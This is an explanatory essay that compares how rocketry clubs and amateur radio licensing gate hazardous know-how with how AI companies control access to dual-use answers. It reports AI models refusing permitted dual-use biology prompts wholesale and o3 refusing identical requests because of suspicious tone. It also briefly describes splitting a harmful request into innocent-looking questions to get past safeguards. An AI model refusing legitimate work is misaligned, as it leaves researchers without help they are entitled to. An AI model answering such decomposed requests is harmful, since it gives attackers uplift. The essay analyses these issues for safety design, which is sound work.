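# How Hobbyist Communities Control Access to Hazardous Know-How, and What AI Access Design Can Learn

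## What hobby gatekeeping controls, and why AI companies face a similar problem

Some hobbies can burn, shock or poison the people who practise them, and sometimes their neighbours. Amateur rocket flyers, radio operators, fusion experimenters and home chemists have each developed rules about who may learn, buy or do the dangerous parts. These rules are gates, which make access depend on a condition, such as reaching a certain age, passing an exam or giving a demonstration in front of witnesses. Companies that run AI assistants now write their own gates because their models can supply a good deal of know-how, meaning practical knowledge of how to do something, including the troubleshooting that written instructions leave out.

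A stranger who wants help with a large rocket motor might go to a rocketry club. Under *HPR Level 1 Procedures*, the National Association of Rocketry's rules for a first high-power certificate in the United States, the newcomer must be at least 18, join the association and bring a rocket they built. Two members who are not relatives ask where its centre of gravity is and how the newcomer worked out that it would fly straight. The members watch the flight in person, since the rules do not accept video, and then check the recovered rocket for damage. By the end, the members know who the newcomer is and how well they build, and have heard them explain their good and bad decisions.

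When the same stranger asks an AI assistant the question, the assistant has the request, the conversation so far and whatever the company has attached to the account. The stranger can claim to hold a certificate just by typing it. Nobody sees the workshop, and nobody will be standing near the launch pad with a personal interest in the answer being right.

### Knowledge, materials, activity and status

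Rocketry has gates on knowledge, materials and the activity itself. The Rocketry Forum, a discussion site, keeps the details of making motors at home in a closed area for certified flyers from the United States. *Level 1 Certification* from the Tripoli Rocketry Association, an American body, entitles members to buy larger commercial motors. The association's *Safety Code* (2024) requires range staff to inspect every rocket and allows the range safety officer to refuse any launch.

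Status differs from the other things gatekeepers control because a certificate does nothing by itself. It is a credential, which is a record from an issuer others trust that the holder has met a stated condition, and it is useful because it gets the holder through other gates. For example, a flyer with a Tripoli card can fly at a National Association of Rocketry launch without repeating the certification process.

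A community's condition for access may have little to do with skill. In an old thread where SCE to AUX and other forum members discussed the closed area, one poster said he was president of the Canadian Association of Rocketry and did certification testing. The forum had still refused him access, which other posters blamed on American export rules.

An AI company mostly controls access to knowledge, though it also controls part of the activity when its assistant runs code or operates a computer for the user. Its position is weaker than a club's because hobby gates back one another up. If a motor-making technique leaks from the closed forum, the reader still has to find materials and somewhere to fly. If an AI company misjudges a question, it can count on later gates only where somebody else has built them. There may be several for a dangerous pathogen and none for an attack on a computer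 network.

### Accidents and malice

A rocket motor can injure the person who flies it or bystanders, and somebody could use what the hobby teaches to deliberately hurt many people. The Tripoli code deals thoroughly with injury to flyers and bystanders, through inspections, recovery systems and minimum distances that the safety officer may increase. It has little on deliberate misuse beyond a ban on poisonous, flammable, incendiary or explosive payloads at Tripoli launches, and a person with such a payload would be unlikely to bring it to one.

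For some years the US government also screened buyers to prevent misuse. Buyers of larger motors needed a federal explosives permit, and applicants went through a background check, as described in *Commerce in Explosives* (2006) from ATF, the federal explosives regulator. ATF left small motors out, partly because it could not have processed so many applicants. More than 1.5 million people bought small motors in 2004, and the agency then had about 8,000 permit holders. In 2009 a court threw out ATF's classification of the usual propellant as an explosive. ATF told the trade in its *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009) that motors containing only that propellant no longer required a federal permit. Club certification continued, but the clubs had designed it to prevent accidents rather than misuse.

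An older National Association of Rocketry page, *Level 3 HPR Certification*, describes the aim as measuring a flyer's competence to avoid gross violations of safe practice, and warns that the programme "is not foolproof". This kind of certification works because the applicant and the examiner both want the rocket to fly and land without hurting anyone. An applicant who fails learns something and comes back better. But a person planning harm also wants the training, and may be the most diligent student in the club. Passing proves that the applicant can fly the rocket. In the Level 1 procedure, the witnesses ask about stability and construction but never about purpose.

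Mistakes are also more serious for a gate against mass harm. If a club wrongly passes one careless flyer in fifty, the result is some wrecked rockets and an occasional injury, and the rule has still made the other forty-nine safer. But one attacker in fifty who gets through a gate against mass harm may alone cause most of the damage it was meant to prevent.

### How clubs extend trust

Clubs usually practise graduated trust, widening access in stages as a person shows competence or reliability.

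Mentorship means that an experienced person guides a learner's work over time. The Tripoli Rocketry Association, for example, runs a programme in which members aged 12 to 17 learn to build and launch high-power rockets under supervision. Staged credentials come in a fixed order, each one a condition for the next: the National Association of Rocketry's *HPR Level 2 Procedures* require a member to hold Level 1, the lowest of three levels, before even sitting the Level 2 exam. Vouching is an existing member's statement that a newcomer is competent or trustworthy, made at some cost to the member if it proves wrong. The two witnesses at a Level 1 flight sign an affidavit, and they can lose their own membership for falsifying it. (An honest misjudgement carries no stated penalty, so the stake is smaller than it first looks.)

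Clubs can combine these. For the top level of certification, the Tripoli Rocketry Association's *Level 3 Certification Procedure* has the candidate choose two members of a technical panel, who comment on the drawings and parts lists before the rocket flies.

All of this depends on a second person who is close enough to observe the newcomer and has something to lose, and a conversation with an assistant includes no such person.

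### The dual-use dilemma

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for AI developers to learn from older dual-use fields such as chemistry, biological engineering and nuclear technology, including from their bad regulations as well as their good ones. *Structured access* (2022) added that a developer worried about one use of a model could vet the users without changing the model's knowledge.

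The models' knowledge has grown since then. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a task with an AI system's help than with their other sources alone. Novices with access to language models often performed at expert level or better, and the models' safeguards did little to slow them. The novices did these tasks at a computer, so the result doesn't show how well they would do at a laboratory bench.

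*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might somebody trying to make a virus harder to stop. The harm depends on who is asking and why, but a safety system that has only the text must treat both people alike. Refusing fails the researcher (an over-refusal), while answering helps the attacker (an under-refusal). Attackers can exploit under-refusals systematically by splitting one plainly harmful request into questions that each look ordinary.

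More context in the chat does not rescue the system, because the user supplies that context and can make it up. Wybitul finds the same weakness in models trained to refuse and in classifiers, the automated filters that read requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous. He proposes to bring in facts that are harder to fake:

1. Domain experts sort sensitive material into categories by risk.
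2. The company attaches a check to each category. Moderate risk might require identity verification, which means confirming who a person is, usually with a government document. High risk might require an existing professional certificate, such as one for work with dangerous pathogens.
3. As the model produces an answer, a classifier decides which category the answer falls into.
4. If the user lacks the credential for it, the system refuses and names the check that would open access. In doubtful cases it may answer but log the exchange more closely.

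The argument is strongest for over-refusals. A company can limit verification to requests it would otherwise refuse, so honest users gain an option and lose nothing. Reducing under-refusals is harder because it means adding checks to material that people can now get freely. Wybitul estimates that a deliberately crude version, in which every question about pathogens triggers a check, would affect 0.85% of all queries. He compares this with the roughly 0.5% that one existing classifier system refuses by mistake. The average understates the burden on biologists, a small group who presumably send most of these queries.

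He concedes that the scheme ties real names to requests, which risks surveillance and leaks, and that some countries do not issue the certificates it relies on. Nobody had tested the full design when he published it. He does not dwell on the possibility that a trained person with bad intentions may well have a biosafety certificate, which, like a rocketry certificate, shows that its holder can handle dangerous material without an accident.

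### Limiting the answer

OpenAI took a different approach in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how o3, an earlier OpenAI model, responded to two wordings of a technical question about setting off fireworks. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise but refused when it sounded a little more suspicious, even though both versions asked for exactly the same information. OpenAI had trained o3 to comply or refuse according to the intent it inferred from the prompt, so a small change of tone was enough to change its response.

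Safe-completion training grades the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to consult a written policy and then choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In a second stage, one grading model scores each answer for safety, *s*, and another for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

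In an example with invented numbers, a detailed, dangerous answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0 gets a reward of 0, and a curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles and refers the reader to the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours the most useful answer that stays within the policy.

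The policy prohibits "meaningful facilitation", which means any response that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance counts, and so does troubleshooting, which is much of what a mentor gives a learner. Intent still matters in one case, when a user states a harmful purpose. The policy then requires refusing even general information that it would otherwise allow.

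GPT-5 Thinking, a safe-completion model, scored higher than o3 on safety across about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic, by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many ways, so a matched pair that differed only in safety training is better evidence. Human reviewers rated slightly more of the safe-completion model's answers safe in that pair (90%, against 87% for the refusal-trained model) and found it the more helpful of the two much more often (in 53% of comparisons, against 30%). GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to biology prompts were also milder than o3's, with 14.7% carrying moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7%.

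Safe-completion disadvantages qualified users because it sets the same limit for everyone instead of guessing who is asking. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, shows GPT-5 declining to give figures for the fireworks question and recommending standards and manuals. A licensed display operator and an anonymous teenager would get the same reply.

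Later tests suggest that the ceiling is hard to maintain. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from several companies on 115 tasks, each written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions, with added paraphrases of the ambiguous ones. When a model stayed on the risky topic but kept its answer general, the answer was still unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 19% when it recast the request as a safer task and gave concrete help. Models may have given general answers to the riskiest prompts, which could explain part of the gap, but keeping an answer general did not guarantee that it was safe. Only 53% of the paraphrase sets received safe answers throughout, and in another 25% the outcome changed with the wording. An AI model graded the answers and disagreed with human raters most on the ambiguous prompts, so the exact percentages should be treated with some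 caution.

Over-refusal also persists, though it varies by company. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on biological research prompts. All three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus in the test refused every dual-use prompt outright, while DeepSeek R1 refused none and at most withheld part of an answer.

OpenAI has begun to take the asker into account again. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still uses the rate of safe completions as the main measure for challenging prompts, but it also describes a safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations, and stricter limits for users the company believes are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company can also make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. These adjustments all restrict users who look risky. Companies have also turned to verified-access programmes,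 which relax safeguards for people who pass a check. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers and then through a programme for defenders.

Researchers have been moving towards the same combination. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests tiers from basic registration to full identity verification, with the option of partial answers. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes opening some restricted biology to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them, while keeping the most dangerous material closed to nearly everyone. It also lists obstacles: people share or fake credentials, institutions vary in how well they supervise, and verifying someone's identity does not establish their intent.

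## High-power rocketry: three levels of certification

Two non-profit bodies in the United States, the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) and the Tripoli Rocketry Association, certify flyers at three levels, each of which allows a larger class of motor. The small cardboard rockets that children launch in parks fall below the first level, so their owners need no certificate.

### Total impulse and the motor letters

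The levels follow a motor's total impulse, which is its thrust added up over the time it burns. If the thrust at time *t* is *F*(*t*) and the motor burns for *T* seconds, the total impulse is

*I* = ∫₀ᵀ *F*(*t*) d*t*

Total impulse is a motor's average thrust multiplied by its burn time, measured in newton-seconds (N·s). A motor that averages 100 newtons for three seconds delivers 300 N·s.

Letters mark the size classes, and the upper limit doubles with each letter. Wasson (2026), in *Yeah, so rockets*, an account of taking up the hobby with two sons, puts the typical park rocket in class C. Class G ends at 160 newton-seconds, H at 320, I at 640, L at 5,120 and O at 40,960. The number after the letter is the average thrust in newtons. Wasson planned to use an L1000 motor, which produces about 1,000 newtons and can therefore burn for about five seconds at most. Wasson expected it to take a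 seven-foot fibreglass rocket to around 12,000 feet at 1.4 times the speed of sound.

NAR's *High Power Rocketry Certifications* and the Tripoli rules divide the letters in the same way:

| Level | Motor letters | Upper limit (N·s) | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H, I | 640 | Witnessed flight |
| 2 | J, K, L | 5,120 | Written exam, then witnessed flight |
| 3 | M, N, O | 40,960 | Design review, then witnessed flight |

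Each level allows eight times the impulse of the one below it, so a Level 3 flyer can use 64 times as much as a Level 1 flyer. Flyers also need a certificate for a few small motors, including some F and G motors. NAR requires one when a motor averages more than 80 newtons of thrust or holds more than 125 grams of propellant, or when the whole rocket weighs more than 1,500 grams.

Impulse is a reasonable basis for a gate because it limits how much energy a rocket can carry. In a simplified case with no gravity or air resistance, a motor of impulse *I* brings a rocket of mass *m* to a speed of *I*/*m*. The rocket's kinetic energy is then *I*²/2*m*, so doubling the impulse in the same rocket would quadruple the energy. In practice, the increase is smaller because flyers put bigger motors in heavier rockets and drag takes away much of the speed.

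A high-power rocket is large enough to kill. NAR's *Safety in Sport Rocketry* (2013), training slides for safety officers, calculates that a 40-pound rocket descending properly under its parachute at 30 feet per second carries about 760 joules, roughly the energy of a .357 Magnum bullet. A rocket spreads that energy over a wider area than a bullet does, and according to the slides, there is no fixed number of joules at which a rocket becomes dangerous. One rocket on a failed Level 3 attempt fell back towards the people running the launch with more than 15,000 joules of energy.

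### Level 1 and Level 2

To earn Level 1, a candidate answers questions, flies a rocket in front of one or more witnesses, and then has the rocket inspected. NAR accepts as witnesses either two adult members, at least one of them certified, or one member who holds Level 2 or 3. The Tripoli Rocketry Association allows only its directors, the heads of its local clubs (called prefects) and members of its Technical Advisory Panel, a group of experienced flyers, to certify candidates. A NAR witness watches the candidate assemble a reloadable motor, while a Tripoli certifier only has to be available for questions.

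Both bodies want the rocket to come back in a condition to fly again. Tripoli asks certifiers to consider whether the flyer could launch it again immediately if given another motor. Damage from the wind dragging the rocket along the ground after a safe landing doesn't count. But a landing faster than 35 feet per second fails the flight, and so does a tangled parachute, even if the rocket is undamaged.

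Tripoli also forbids its certifiers to add conditions, such as extra flying experience, or to fail a flight on grounds that aren't listed. It wants all certifiers to apply the rules equally. This protects newcomers, who know in advance what they have to do and don't depend on whether the local prefect likes them. A certifier may reject a rocket with so many ready-made parts that it doesn't show the candidate's own ability, but has no general power to postpone certification for a candidate who seems careless or evasive.

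Tripoli leaves that kind of judgement to the range safety officer at each launch. If the officer unfairly refuses a flight, the flyer loses an afternoon, but an unfair certifier could keep the flyer from using the larger motors at all.

Level 2 adds a written exam. NAR draws 40 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from a published pool of 100, and candidates need 35 correct answers. Someone who had learned 90 of the 100 would get about 36 right without guessing. The questions cover regulations, motor labels, range practice and what keeps a rocket stable. Candidates take the exam online and can try a different version immediately after failing once, but must wait a week after failing twice. Because the pool is public, the exam mostly shows that a flyer has studied the rules. That is probably all NAR needs, since the certification flight tests how well the flyer can build a rocket. In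 2012 the Tripoli Rocketry Association gave its study guide to every member and had prefects, panel members or directors give the exam, much as volunteers do for American amateur radio licences.

Level 1 is fairly cheap, at about $175 before glue, shipping and travel. Oklahoma State University's *Member Resources*, a guide for its student rocket club, lists Tripoli student membership at $20 a year, a suitable cardboard kit at about $108 and Level 1 motors from $47. Travel can be the larger burden, since a launch needs a lot of empty land. Wasson lives just under four hours' drive from the Kansas field where the family flies. Wasson flew for Level 1 about a year after first visiting that field and earned Level 2 the following spring.

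### Level 3 and the two advisers

For Level 3, experienced flyers review the design before the candidate starts building. The Tripoli Rocketry Association's *Level 3 Certification* first requires three successful, logged flights on Level 2 motors, counting the Level 2 certification flight. In at least two of them, an electronic controller must have ejected a parachute. In smaller rockets, a charge in the motor often does this instead.

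The candidate then chooses two advisers from the Technical Advisory Panel and sends them the log and a design document. The document contains dimensioned drawings, a parts list, a wiring diagram for the recovery electronics and computer simulations of the flight. The advisers comment on weak points and can ask the candidate to rework some of the design. The candidate may start building only after both advisers have signed.

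During construction, the candidate sends progress reports and photographs. The candidate must personally assemble the fins, motor mount, electronics bay and recovery harness, so a flyer can't buy a finished rocket and certify with it. One adviser later checks the rocket against the approved plans, watches the flight and inspects the recovered rocket. The National Association of Rocketry (NAR) has a similar process but also asks for photographs of any feature that later assembly will hide, with a ruler or coin for scale.

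Reviewing plans first is useful because some mistakes are hard to see in a finished rocket and expensive to correct. It also gives the advisers much more evidence than a Level 1 witness has, because they see the candidate's calculations and how the candidate responds when someone finds a fault. A person who had exaggerated their experience would have to keep up the pretence with two specialists through drawings, revisions and progress reports.

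The rocket must carry two complete and separate electronic recovery systems, each with its own battery, switch, controller and ejection charge. If each system failed once in 20 flights (an invented figure) and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 400 flights (1/20 × 1/20). But some mistakes can defeat both systems at once. Even two perfect controllers won't help if the flyer has packed a shared parachute badly. NAR's training material attributes most electronic failures to the user, and a user who misunderstands one controller may well misunderstand both.

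A candidate fails if any of these happens:

- the motor bursts or comes out of the rocket
- the recovery system doesn't deploy properly, or the main parachute of a two-parachute rocket comes out at the top of the flight
- a part falls without a recovery system
- the rocket lands faster than 35 feet per second, or with too much damage to fly again
- it goes above the permitted altitude or drifts out of the permitted area
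- the flight breaks any other part of the safety code.

The ban on extra conditions also applies at Level 3, where NAR has taken a different view. In its June 2024 procedure, NAR expected "significant" Level 2 experience without fixing an amount, and let the committee member mentoring the project decide whether the candidate had enough. A flight log was helpful but optional. NAR's current summary requires a log of at least three Level 2 flights, which is closer to Tripoli's countable rule. Three is a low number, though, and under the 2024 procedure mentors could have asked for ten flights from a candidate they had doubts about.

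### Young flyers and new safety officers

People under 18 can't hold an ordinary certificate, but NAR and Tripoli each have a supervised route for them. NAR's junior programme takes members aged 14 to 17 through roughly the Level 1 procedure and lets them fly H and I motors. An adult has to buy and handle the motors because the law restricts who may do so. Tripoli's mentoring programme starts at 12 and allows young flyers at the high-power launch pads only under the direct supervision of a certified adult. Wasson writes that after certifying as juniors, the two sons could fly anything their father could, as long as he supervised. That permission is broader than NAR's, and it makes the limit depend on the supervisor's competence.

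Safety officers learn by doing the job next to someone who already does it. Under NAR's *Trained Safety Officer Program* (2012), a certified flyer checks in 15 high-power rockets, oversees 10 high-power launches and evaluates one launch site, all with a mentor who holds Level 2 or 3. At least three of the check-ins must involve electronic recovery. NAR asks people who finish the programme to mentor others.

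Under the check-in guidance, the officer inspects the rocket and also asks whether anything about it worries its owner and what they have done about it. If the answers reveal a lack of knowledge, the officer should consider a closer inspection. The officer should also be cautious when an owner says "It's flown before," because parts that slid apart smoothly in a dry winter may stick in a humid summer. The officer has no obligation to let a rocket fly, even if the owner has driven a long way to the launch.

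### What enforces the levels

Motor sellers are the first to check a flyer's certification. Tripoli Rocketry Association's *High Power Certification Overview* offers a downloadable list of all current members and their levels, updated weekly, so that sellers and clubs can confirm a certificate. The list is convenient and hard to forge, but it gives members no privacy, because anyone who downloads it can see who may buy the largest motors. An AI assistant could in principle read the same list, but typing in a name from it would not prove that the name was the user's own.

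Certificates also carry over between organisations. Tripoli will match a level that a flyer earned with NAR or with the Canadian or British associations. The Canadian association has four levels, with separate levels for H and I motors, so a Canadian Level 2 becomes a Tripoli Level 1.

The range safety officer is the next check. Under Tripoli's safety code, this person must hold at least Level 2 certification, and not even the launch director can overrule them on safety. The code also sets safety rules that apply regardless of the flyer's skill. People must stay at least 100 feet from a rocket with a single J motor and 1,500 feet from one with a single O motor, and spectators may not enter the launch areas.

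Insurance gives clubs a financial reason to follow the code. Tripoli's policy covers launches that comply with it, so a club that ignored the rules would risk an uninsured injury claim. ROC, a rocketry club in California, tells candidates they must be insured members of one of the two bodies before they can certify.

Outside bodies write some of the clubs' rules. Lubliner, the chairman of NAR's safety committee, told members in August 2024 that NAR's codes depend partly on outside expertise. The National Fire Protection Association, an American standards body, publishes separate codes for model rockets, high-power rockets and motor manufacture. These become law where a state or local authority adopts them. According to NAR's guide for safety officers, its age and certificate checks come from the fire codes and federal consumer-product rules.

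An individual certificate doesn't replace the requirements of aviation law. According to NAR's *Safety in High Power Rocketry* (2017), a club must apply to the Federal Aviation Administration more than 45 days ahead for a waiver, which permits high-power flights at a given place and time. The club must describe the rockets, altitudes and site, and notify air traffic controllers before flying so that pilots get a warning. The agency refuses altitudes that would interfere with air traffic.

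These checks reinforce one another for people who want to take part in the hobby, because a flyer who lost their certificate would also lose access to sellers, insured launches and most legal places to fly. But someone with a motor and a private field could avoid nearly all of the checks. Launching a high-power rocket without permission would break aviation law, but no safety officer would be there to stop them.

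### Home-made motors

Tripoli lets members certified at Level 2 or above fly motors they have made themselves, which it calls research motors, if they stay within the impulse limit of their own certificate (Tripoli Rocketry Association, 2024). The motor must be for its makers' own use, and nobody may use one at a Tripoli launch if it has been sold for a profit. Otherwise a small manufacturer could sell untested motors by calling them research. Tripoli also restricts propellant types and motor case materials, so that a bursting case is less likely to throw sharp fragments.

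NAR doesn't allow home-made motors at its launches, even for visiting Tripoli members who could fly them at Tripoli launches. *L1 Certification*, a guide on the wiki of the student space group Stanford SSI, summarises the NAR rule as allowing only certified, commercially made motors. Oklahoma State's club gives the use of research (home-made) motors as one reason it registers its students with Tripoli.

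Level 2 certification is an odd qualification for making motors because it tests flying. Candidates answer questions about regulations and safety, then fly a certified motor that someone else designed and tested. They never have to show that they can prepare propellant without getting hurt. A Level 2 flyer has at least spent time around experienced people and knows how to behave on a range, which protects everyone else at the launch. But the riskiest part of making a motor happens earlier, at home, where Tripoli doesn't inspect.

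Some hobby forums also restrict discussion of making motors. On The Rocketry Forum, information has to stay in the closed area for certified American flyers only if it isn't widely available in published works. Posting a propellant formula elsewhere on the site typically earns four penalty points, and a member who collects 12 points in a year, or three infractions, is banned temporarily or permanently. Flyers with a Level 1 certificate can apply for access, so they can read about making motors before they are allowed to fly a homemade one at a Tripoli launch.

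Members disagreed about the restriction in the thread started by SCE to AUX. Supporters argued that the techniques are dangerous when done badly, and that Level 1 is a very low hurdle for anyone serious. Opponents said that keeping other adults from learning would create an elite. One of them promised to go back to a worn copy of an old amateur rocket manual, which illustrates how little the closed area can keep secret. The restriction probably does more to stop a curious teenager from stumbling on instructions than to stop a determined adult from finding them. It also means that beginners' questions reach people who have at least built and flown something.

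### The case against the explosives bureau

The clubs' certificates matter more today because a lawsuit ended the federal permit requirement for larger hobby motors. In February 2000, Tripoli and NAR sued ATF over its treatment of APCP, the composite propellant in most hobby motors. According to ATF (2006), the clubs argued that APCP does not "function by explosion" and so didn't belong on the list of regulated explosives. ATF said APCP belonged on the list because it deflagrates, meaning it burns rapidly without detonating. ATF's exemption for small motors covered only those with up to 62.5 grams of propellant.

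In 2006 an appeals court sent the case back to ATF because the agency had never clearly explained its classification of APCP or the standards behind it. ATF reconsidered and reached the same conclusion that October. The clubs then pointed to evidence that APCP can burn more slowly than the threshold speed ATF had chosen.

On 16 March 2009, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the clubs in *Tripoli Rocketry Association v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms* (2009). The court called the classification "arbitrary and capricious" because ATF had given no reason for rejecting the contrary evidence. The judge cancelled the rule rather than leave it in force while ATF tried again, because the clubs had waited nine years, ATF had already had one chance to repair its reasoning, and cancellation didn't seem to pose a serious threat to public safety.

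The clubs won because ATF had reasoned badly, so the ruling provides little evidence of how well the clubs control who gets motors. The court did not compare club certification with federal permits. It also did not decide that APCP can never count as an explosive, and it left ATF free to write a better-reasoned rule or ask Congress for a law.

ATF did not appeal. In May 2009 the two clubs' presidents told members that the clubs' own limits still applied (Good and Barber, 2009, *Joint Statement on the BATFE Litigation*). They "strongly" encouraged sellers to keep selling only to suitably certified customers, and called self-regulation essential to keeping the new freedom. In July ATF wrote to the trade that igniters and most black powder remained under federal control. It also encouraged permit holders to continue storing APCP securely, although the law no longer required it.

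The clubs did not replace the federal background check. But they gained a strong reason to maintain their own access controls, because a serious accident or crime involving a hobby motor could lead to renewed federal regulation.

### Failure rates and accidents

The best-known safety figure in the hobby is an average failure rate of 8.5%. According to NAR's 2013 slides, it comes from a 2005 review by the association's safety committee, which found 523 failures in 6,169 flights. The committee checked the result against two independent sets of 4,546 and 9,622 flights. About three quarters of the failures were in recovery, such as a parachute that didn't come out or a rocket that separated into loose pieces. Most of the rest were unstable flights. Rockets with several motors failed about twice as often as simple ones, and about one in ten of them dived nose-first into the ground.

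NAR's 2017 slides attribute the same 8.5% to more than 20,000 flight reports from 2006 to 2010, but their chart shows 523 failures in 6,169 flights. The three samples in the older slides add up to 20,337, so "more than 20,000" is probably the pooled total, though the dates don't agree. NOVAAR, a NAR club, collected records of all 5,092 flights on its range from 2007 to 2009 and counted 374 (7%) as unsafe. Recovery problems accounted for 230 of those. The two rates are close but may not measure the same thing, since NAR counted failures and NOVAAR counted unsafe flights.

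The figures don't show that certification reduces accidents. Most of the flights in NAR's review were model rockets, whose flyers generally need no certificate. The review counted failed flights, not injuries, and didn't compare certified flyers with uncertified ones. NOVAAR did find that rockets with D to G motors, mostly below the certification threshold, were among the most likely to have problems. This pattern would fit with certification making people safer, but inexperience could explain it just as well, since the slides single out a student contest as a source of these flights. A fair test would compare certified and uncertified flyers using similar motors, but clubs and sellers work hard to prevent uncertified people from flying motors that require certification.

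NAR warns that the programme is "not foolproof" because one good demonstration doesn't guarantee consistently safe flying, and it adds that certification can't replace competent range staff. A NAR certificate stays valid as long as the member pays dues, and NAR will restore it on request after a lapse. Tripoli is stricter about lapses. Level 2 and 3 flyers whose membership has lapsed for more than two years must retake the written exam, and after five years every certificate resets to zero. Neither body requires paid-up members to repeat a witnessed flight, even if they haven't launched anything for ten years.

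Newer evidence is thinner and mostly anecdotal. NAR held a national launch in Colorado in 2023. The host club's account, San Luis Valley Rocketeers' *Be Safe. Have Fun. Pay It Forward* (2023), reports many unstable flights and too many rockets coming down over or behind the camp, though it describes daily operations as having gone pretty well. Without a count of flights, nobody can tell whether that weekend was worse than the old average.

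Deaths are rare, and the known ones have little to do with the motors that certification controls. ROC (2015) reported that a rocket had struck and killed a Scout leader at a Boy Scout launch in California that November. NAR's 2017 slides mention a recent death, apparently this one, and attribute it to a model rocket. They also mention several recent injuries from high-power rockets. Power lines had killed five people in 15 years, all while they were trying to retrieve rockets, and none at a NAR or Tripoli launch. Both clubs tell flyers never to retrieve a rocket from a power line, but families who fly rockets in a park may not hear a rule taught at club launches.

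Flight records also miss accidents away from the range. CBS News' *Man charged for rocket explosion that led to shelter-in-place at Mass. school* (2026) reports that a man appeared in court in December 2026 on charges over a rocket explosion near a Massachusetts high school, which had told people to shelter in place. During the 2023 launch in Colorado, a motor caught fire in a participant's hotel room, and the explosion brought down drywall and ceiling panels. A local fire official quoted in Alamosa News' *Rocket malfunction leads to explosion and small fire in hotel room* blamed a fault in the rocket's electronics. No safety officer checks hotel rooms for compliance with Tripoli's code, which keeps igniters out of high-power motors until the rocket is at the pad or in a separate preparation area.

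## Amateur radio: licences examined by volunteers

Private clubs issue certificates in rocketry, but in American amateur radio the government issues the licences and volunteers from the hobby examine applicants. Amateur radio operators, often called hams, talk to one another by voice, text or Morse code on frequencies that governments set aside for non-commercial use. Transmitting on these frequencies in the United States requires a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, television and telephone networks.

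The licence controls transmitting and very little else. Anyone may listen to the amateur bands or study how a transmitter works, and the FCC notes that examiners draw their questions from public pools. Anyone can also buy a transmitter. *"RFI Bill" Becomes Law; Amateur Radio Benefits!* (Clift, 1982) describes how the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the hobby's national association, wanted dealers to ask for a licence before selling a transmitter. Senate staff left the idea out of a 1981 bill because they thought it was controversial enough to keep the rest from passing.

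### The hazards and the three classes

The main hazard is interference with other people's communications. Short-wave signals, below 30 megahertz, can bounce off the upper atmosphere, so a badly adjusted transmitter can disturb people on other continents. Interference can also affect emergency services. ARRL's *FCC Consent Decree Requires Radio Amateur to Relinquish His License* (2014) reports that a Florida ham gave up his licence to settle a case about transmissions that interfered with a sheriff's radio system.

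Hams can also hurt themselves. Some large amplifiers run at lethal voltages and hold a charge after the owner switches them off. Strong radio energy heats body tissue, so the FCC limits how much hams may expose themselves and their neighbours to it. Those limits are under review. According to ARRL's *FCC and HHS Initiate New Proceedings on RF Exposure* (2026), the FCC and the US health department asked for comments in September 2026, but the current rules still apply.

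The FCC generally doesn't approve amateur transmitters before people use them. Hams may design, build and modify their own, which is a large part of the hobby's appeal. The FCC therefore has to rely on the operator's competence.

The amateur licence was not designed to stop an enemy. ARRL's *A History of Amateur Radio License Changes* records that in 1940 the FCC required fingerprints, a photograph and proof of citizenship from every licensee. Amateur activity stopped from 1942 to 1945, as it had during the First World War. When the government feared spies, it closed the bands to all amateurs, regardless of their exam results.

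ARRL's *FCC Licenses and Amateur Radio* describes the three classes now open to new licensees. Each requires the exams for the classes below it.

| Class | Questions | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | 35 | All amateur frequencies above 30 megahertz, and limited short-wave use |
| General | 35 | Some use of every amateur band, including worldwide communication |
| Amateur Extra | 50 | Everything open to American amateurs |

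The Technician exam is not hard to pass by memory. A candidate needs 26 correct answers out of 35, and each question has four choices. Someone who had memorised two thirds of the question pool and guessed the rest would average about 26 (35 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4) = 26.25). But the current pool has 409 questions, according to ARRL's *New Technician Question Pool Takes Effect July 1* (2026), so even a candidate who relies on memory has to read a good deal about regulations, circuits and safety. Radio candidates take no practical test, whereas rocketry has a witnessed flight.

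### How volunteers run an exam

The *W5YI Volunteer Examiner's Manual* (2024) sets out the exam procedure. W5YI Licensing Services is one of 14 Volunteer Examiner Coordinators, private organisations that connect the examiners with the FCC.

1. A coordinator accredits the examiners. At W5YI, the leader of an active exam team must sponsor each new examiner, who has to disclose whether any other coordinator has refused or removed them.
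2. At least three examiners run the session. They generally hold a higher class than the one they are examining for, so a General licensee can examine Technicians. Extra licensees can examine for all three classes, since there is nothing above Extra.
3. The examiners check the applicant's identity, preferably with a government photo ID. A parent can vouch for a child who has none.
4. They watch the applicant take the exam and must stop it at any sign of cheating. An applicant who fails may try again the same day if the team agrees, with a different set of questions.
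5. Three examiners certify the result.
6. The coordinator checks the paperwork and sends it to the FCC. The applicant may transmit once the licence appears in the FCC's public database.

Radio applicants don't have to join a club, take a class or buy a study guide, and if they dislike one team of examiners, they can find another. Rocketry organisations certify only their own members, so a newcomer who falls out with the club can't get certified elsewhere.

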